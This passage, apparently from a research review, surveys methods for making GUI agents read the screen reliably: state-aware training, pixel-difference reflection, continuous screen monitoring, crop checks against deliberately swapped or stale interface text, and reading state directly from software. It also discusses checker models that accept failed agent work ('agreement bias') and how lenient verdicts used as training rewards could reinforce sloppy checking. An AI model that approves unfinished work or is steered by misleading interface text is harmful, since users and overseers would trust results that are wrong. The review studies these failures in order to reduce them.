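The paper's headline gain of over 30% is in percentage points of exact match, and only two of the four agents reached it. The drop in needless clicks is more impressive, though it came with a small rise in switches wrongly left alone, from 1.3–3.3% to 4.2–5.5%. These two mistakes are now about equally common, as one would expect if the agents sometimes misread a switch but no longer favour clicking. About four fifths of the remaining errors are clicks that miss the switch.

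The trained agents' choices may be less accurate than they look. About 9% of the benchmark's state labels are wrong, so an agent that read every switch perfectly would match only about 91% of them. The trained agents matched 96%. They had learned from labels made by the same two models that labelled the benchmark, so they probably picked up some of those models' mistakes.

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents have to learn this reasoning through training. The prompt barely helped AgentCPM-GUI-8B, but it removed over 40% of UI-TARS-7B's needless clicks. Prompting is a weak remedy for these small agents, but it can still help. A simpler instruction had already more than halved GPT-5's needless clicks.

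Training on switches did not harm other skills. UI-TARS-7B completed 20.17% of tasks on GUI-Odyssey, a set of long phone tasks, up from 7.14%. Some of that gain may come from further training on GUI-Odyssey's training examples rather than from the new reasoning. On 20 switch tasks in a live Android emulator, OS-Atlas-7B went from 2 successes to 11, AgentCPM-GUI-8B from 4 to 8.5 (half-finished tasks count as half) and UI-TARS-7B from 7 to 8.

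StaR applies to states that the agent knows it has to check. A request to turn on Wi-Fi names the setting, so the agent can look for the switch. A request to save a file, however, gives the agent no reason to look for a dialog about replacing an existing one.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reliable GUI Agents Under Imperfect Priors*, apply a similar idea to stored procedures, which some agents look up before they act. They compared 176 tasks across old and new versions of 20 popular apps and found that only 44% still needed the same steps. They then trained agents on procedures they had deliberately damaged, for example by deleting a step or replacing the ending. Before each action, the agent has to decide whether to follow the procedure, use part of it or ignore it. The researchers report that the trained agents are better at rejecting wrong procedures. Here the outdated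 expectation is text in the agent's input, whereas the expectation that led GPT-5 to search for Word's Review tab came from its training.

### Comparing the screen before and after an action

Many agents divide the work among a planner, an operator that carries out the plan, and a reflector that judges whether each action succeeded. All three can be the same model with different prompts. The reflector normally receives the screenshots from before and after the action, along with the action's intended result, and judges success in one step.

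Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, examined 223 failed tasks by an agent of this kind and attributed 61 of the failures to the reflector. In 43 of those, the reflector misidentified what had changed on the screen. In the other 18, it identified the changes correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The counts don't show whether, in the 43 cases, it overlooked a small change or reported the one it expected.

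Their remedy, Evidence-First Reflection, separates the two jobs.

1. An ordinary program compares the two screenshots pixel by pixel and draws numbered boxes around the regions that changed. It also marks where the agent clicked.
2. The model describes the change in each box and discards irrelevant ones, such as a clock moving on. It knows that the agent clicked at certain coordinates, but not what the click was for.
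3. The model receives the remaining descriptions, the marked screenshots and the purpose of the action, and judges whether the action succeeded.

Over three runs with each of four models, the success rate rose by an average of 5.94 points on 361 OSWorld tasks and 4.95 points on 154 Windows tasks. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, went from 52.36% to 59.74% on OSWorld. For GUI-Owl-32B, the researchers checked the reflector's verdicts by hand and found them 7.11% more accurate. The extra model call made tasks take 13–16% longer on average and use 15–18% more tokens.

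Ma and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These are GUI-Owl-32B's results on OSWorld.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reflector | 37.86 |
| Boxes only, with a verdict in one go | 38.13 |
| Description before verdict, without boxes | 42.11 |
| Full method | 44.83 |
| Full method, but the model knows the purpose while describing | 43.45 |
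| Full method, but the final verdict uses only the descriptions | 34.25 |

The boxes alone barely helped. Most of the gain came from describing the changes before judging them. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-8B made fewer errors on altered pictures when it first described the relevant detail.

The version in which the model knows the purpose is the most direct evidence here about expectation. Like the proposed test of one screenshot with and without the agent's history, it keeps the images the same and changes only the information about the intended result. Knowing the purpose lowered the success rate by 1.38 points, or about five tasks. Repeated runs of the full method with this model usually differed by much less, so the effect may be real, but it is small. The comparison may understate the effect because the model can often guess a click's purpose from the button under the marker, even without being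 told, and because the researchers measured completed tasks, not the accuracy of the descriptions.

The method works well when an action has no effect. If a click misses the Save button, the program finds no relevant change and draws no box that the model could mistake for success. But if the program takes the second screenshot before a dialog appears, the comparison will miss the dialog.

### Watching the screen between steps

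*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this timing problem. Agents usually wait a fixed time between an action and the next screenshot, from 0 to 10 seconds in OSWorld's official agent scripts. The screen can change again while the agent's model is computing its next action.

NightWatch adds a second vision-language model, with only 0.8 billion parameters, that monitors the screen continuously. This model answers 16 fixed questions that apply to any program. The questions cover whether the screen is still changing, whether a dialog or error has appeared, whether the element the agent wants to click is still there, and whether the last action had a visible effect. Simple rules map the answers to one of three interventions.

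- If something important appears while the main model is thinking, the system stops it and starts the step again with a new screenshot.
- If the target has gone or something covers it, the system discards the click.
- Once the screen has settled after an action, the system takes the next screenshot at once.

In one colour-matching game, the agent chose the cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on the orange square, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt.

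The researchers ran 100 OSWorld tasks three times each with the large model MiMo-V2.6-Flash. With NightWatch, the share of steps with a screenshot taken too early fell from 9.6% to 2.6%. The share of actions made outdated by a screen change before the program carried them out fell from 17.4% to 8.3%. Time spent outside the main model's reasoning fell by a third, but the whole task was only 8% faster.

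The success rate hardly changed, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%, and both figures varied by about four points between runs. Bad timing was therefore probably not the main reason these agents failed on OSWorld, where little on the screen changes by itself. In the 11 tasks that failed in every run with and without NightWatch, the agent mostly ended the task itself with a wrong result, and better timing can't correct an agent that misjudges an up-to-date picture of the screen.

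On 49 web tasks with moving content, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2% with the same large model and stayed at 34.7% with a smaller one. The rise is uncertain because the baseline, an ordinary fixed wait, scored 33.3% when Su and colleagues rebuilt it inside their own software. The two versions of the baseline differed by 6.2 percentage points, more than the reported gain of 4.7.

NightWatch needs a graphics card to run the small model but adds almost nothing to the cost of running the main one. It cannot help when the screen changes faster than the main model can produce an action, because every screenshot is then out of date by the time the agent acts.

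The three rules don't use the small model's answers about whether the last action had an effect. After a failed save, NightWatch can make sure the agent receives a picture that includes the dialog, but the agent still has to read the picture.

### Checking the target in the pixels

Most of these trials compare one remedy with no remedy, but Zhang and colleagues compared several on the same tasks. They gave agents interface text that contradicted the screen. The agents had to click an element on a simple web page by giving its number in a list. In one condition, the researchers swapped the target's text in the list with another element's. In the other, the list contained an entry for something no longer on the screen.

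They tested four open models in four ways:

- with no defence
- with an instruction to trust the screenshot over the text
- with a check that crops the chosen element out of the screenshot, asks the model whether the crop shows the target, and refuses the click if it doesn't
- with the same check followed, after a failure, by a search through the other elements for one that does show the target

The table gives the range across the four models. A refused click counts as a task error.

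| Remedy | Task errors, swapped text (%) | Followed the swapped text (%) | Task errors, stale entry (%) | Followed the stale entry (%) | Extra model calls per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96–100 | 93–98 | 76–99 | 69–95 | 0 |
| Instruction to trust the pixels | 95–100 | 92–97 | 73–99 | 63–95 | 0 |
| Check and refuse | 96–100 | 22–38 | 79–99 | 0 | 1 |
| Check and search again | 56–75 | 28–43 | 46–66 | 3–7 | 1.8–2.0 |

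The instruction failed even though a similar one had almost closed GPT-5.4's Perception-Fusion Gap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the answer. Suppose a page shows Save on the left and Cancel on the right, but the list swaps their names. Asked for the left button's label, a model can read "Save" from the picture. To click Save, it has to give a number from the list, where the entry named "Save" is now the button on the right. Even if the model treats the picture as fully reliable, it can choose that entry, because matching names is the easiest way to get from the picture to a number. The models could have matched the buttons by position instead, since the positions were still correct, but they rarely did.

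This explanation is plausible. But the instruction worked on GPT-5.4's stated beliefs and failed on the actions of four open models, so the difference may also come partly from how well each model follows instructions.

Refusing a doubtful click prevents harm but doesn't complete the task. The check blocked 59–77% of clicks where the text and screen conflicted, but the task error rate did not change. Searching again lowered the error rate by 24 to 44 percentage points on tasks with swapped text, though more than half of them still failed. It hardly affected tasks with correct text. On crowded phone screens, the search needed 3.3 to 5.5 extra calls per action and fixed only some of the errors. It also relies on the listed positions, so it doesn't protect against errors in them.

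With swapped text, the check still let through 22–38% of the wrong clicks, so the model apparently approved crops that did not show the target. The question "Does this show the target?" encourages the model to answer yes. Asking it what the crop shows might catch more wrong clicks.

An agent can instead answer with screen coordinates, so that it doesn't need the list. Two agents trained to do this, UGround-7B and Aguvis-7B, followed the swapped text only 2–7% of the time. But text about an element that was not on the screen still misled agents that answered with coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL clicked where the element was supposed to be in 84% of cases, and OS-Atlas did so every time.

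### Reading the state from the software

An agent could avoid misreading screens by not using them. In *ASIL*, Xie and Chen (2026) give the agent a structured text description of the program's state, taken from the program's files, its scripting system or a network service. The agent replies with commands, such as one to set a cell's value, and the next description shows whether the value changed.

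In a test of 380 tasks in 15 programs, GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% of the tasks with ASIL and 6.6% with screenshots and clicks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 81.2% with ASIL and 26.6% with screenshots and clicks. The screenshot agents were allowed up to 50 steps, while the ASIL agents were allowed up to 15 and used fewer than five on average.

ASIL changes what the agent does as well as what it sees, so the gap doesn't measure how often the models misread the screen. One command can replace a long series of clicks, any of which could miss. The ASIL prompts also contained hints about what would count as success, which the screenshot prompts lacked, but these explain little of the difference. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 29 times with the hints and 26 without.

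Two further comparisons suggest that much of the gain comes from convenient commands. On 60 tasks in LibreOffice, ASIL beat the program's own scripting interface, which also needs no screenshots, by 28 to 38 points. When Xie and Chen added screenshots to ASIL on 44 tasks in the image editor GIMP, the average score barely changed, from 44.1 to 43.7.

The tool in *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) first looks for its target in the accessibility tree. If the tree doesn't help, it tries text recognition, and only then uses the screen image as a whole. After each action, it checks the program again for evidence of success, such as a changed field or a closed dialog. If the evidence is weak, it records that instead of treating the action as confirmed.

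With this tool, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 50.00% of a set of Mac tasks, up from 41.06%. The gain was 10.04 points for programs with good accessibility data and 5.55 points for the rest. Liu and colleagues also report gains for three other agents on 96 tasks, but those figures are less reliable because they use the best of three runs for each task, one without the tool and two with it. An agent with three attempts will usually beat an agent with one even if the tool has no effect. The smallest of these gains, for Goose, was two tasks.

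Both systems rely on text that may not match the screen, and the risk depends on where the text comes from. ASIL reads the state again after each command, often from the file or service that the command has just changed, so the description has little time to become outdated. But programs don't always keep an accessibility tree current. Zhang and colleagues cite a hand-checked collection of Android screens in which 10.6% of the listed elements had no valid counterpart in the picture, and 37.4% of the screens had at least one such element.

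An error in the accessibility tree is especially dangerous for an agent that uses the tree first, because models tend to follow written text even when they can read the conflicting screen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accessibility data can be missing, wrong or stale, and list stronger checks against the visible text as future work. Cropping the chosen element, as Zhang and colleagues did, could provide such a check. The extra calls it requires would be easier to justify before an action that is hard to undo.

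### Checkers that share the agent's expectation

In several of these remedies, a vision-language model checks its own work or another model's. If both the agent and the checker expect a save to succeed, both may overlook the same dialog. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each misses 10% of open dialogs. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dialogs get past both. If they share the same expectation, the checker may miss every dialog the agent missed, and the check then takes extra computation without catching anything.

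In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models from more than 13 families judge thousands of recorded runs by agents on websites, computers and robots. The models strongly tended to accept failed work as successful, which the researchers call agreement bias. This bias appeared across the models, and giving them more computation while judging did not remove it. The researchers' two-step method, self-grounded verification, raised the detection of failures by 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by 14. Accuracy rose less because it also counts successful runs, most of which a lenient judge already gets right.

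Agreement bias may be a different failure from seeing four legs on a five-legged dog. A judge may misread the final screen, but it may also read the screen correctly and still accept the agent's account, or just tend to approve. The effect on the user is the same in each case. Wrong verdicts could also affect future agents, because developers use such verdicts as rewards in training. Rewarding an agent for an unfinished task could make it less likely to check for the dialog next time.

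Wu and colleagues raise a different objection to separate checkers. They argue that current agents read switches too poorly to be reliable checkers, and that a model that could read them reliably should do the task itself. Results from Ma and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their checker was the same model as the agent, but its verdicts improved when it first had to describe the changes without knowing their purpose. This suggests that a checker doesn't have to see better than the agent if it is asked a different question and given less of the agent's account.

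Evidence that doesn't come from a model's judgement is a stronger safeguard. In Evidence-First Reflection, an ordinary program finds the changed regions, so the model's expectations can't cause them to be missed, although the model can still misdescribe what they contain. Su and colleagues trained a small model to tell when a screen has settled. Some of the training labels were based on what happened next in the screen recording, so those labels did not depend on another model's judgement.

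For a save, the simplest such evidence is the file itself. A program can check whether the file exists and when it last changed, regardless of what the agent expects. But someone has to write a separate check for each type of result, and some software has no file, script or service through which a program can read the result. Xie and Chen's method does not cover functions that exist only in such software, and an agent using those functions still depends on the screen.
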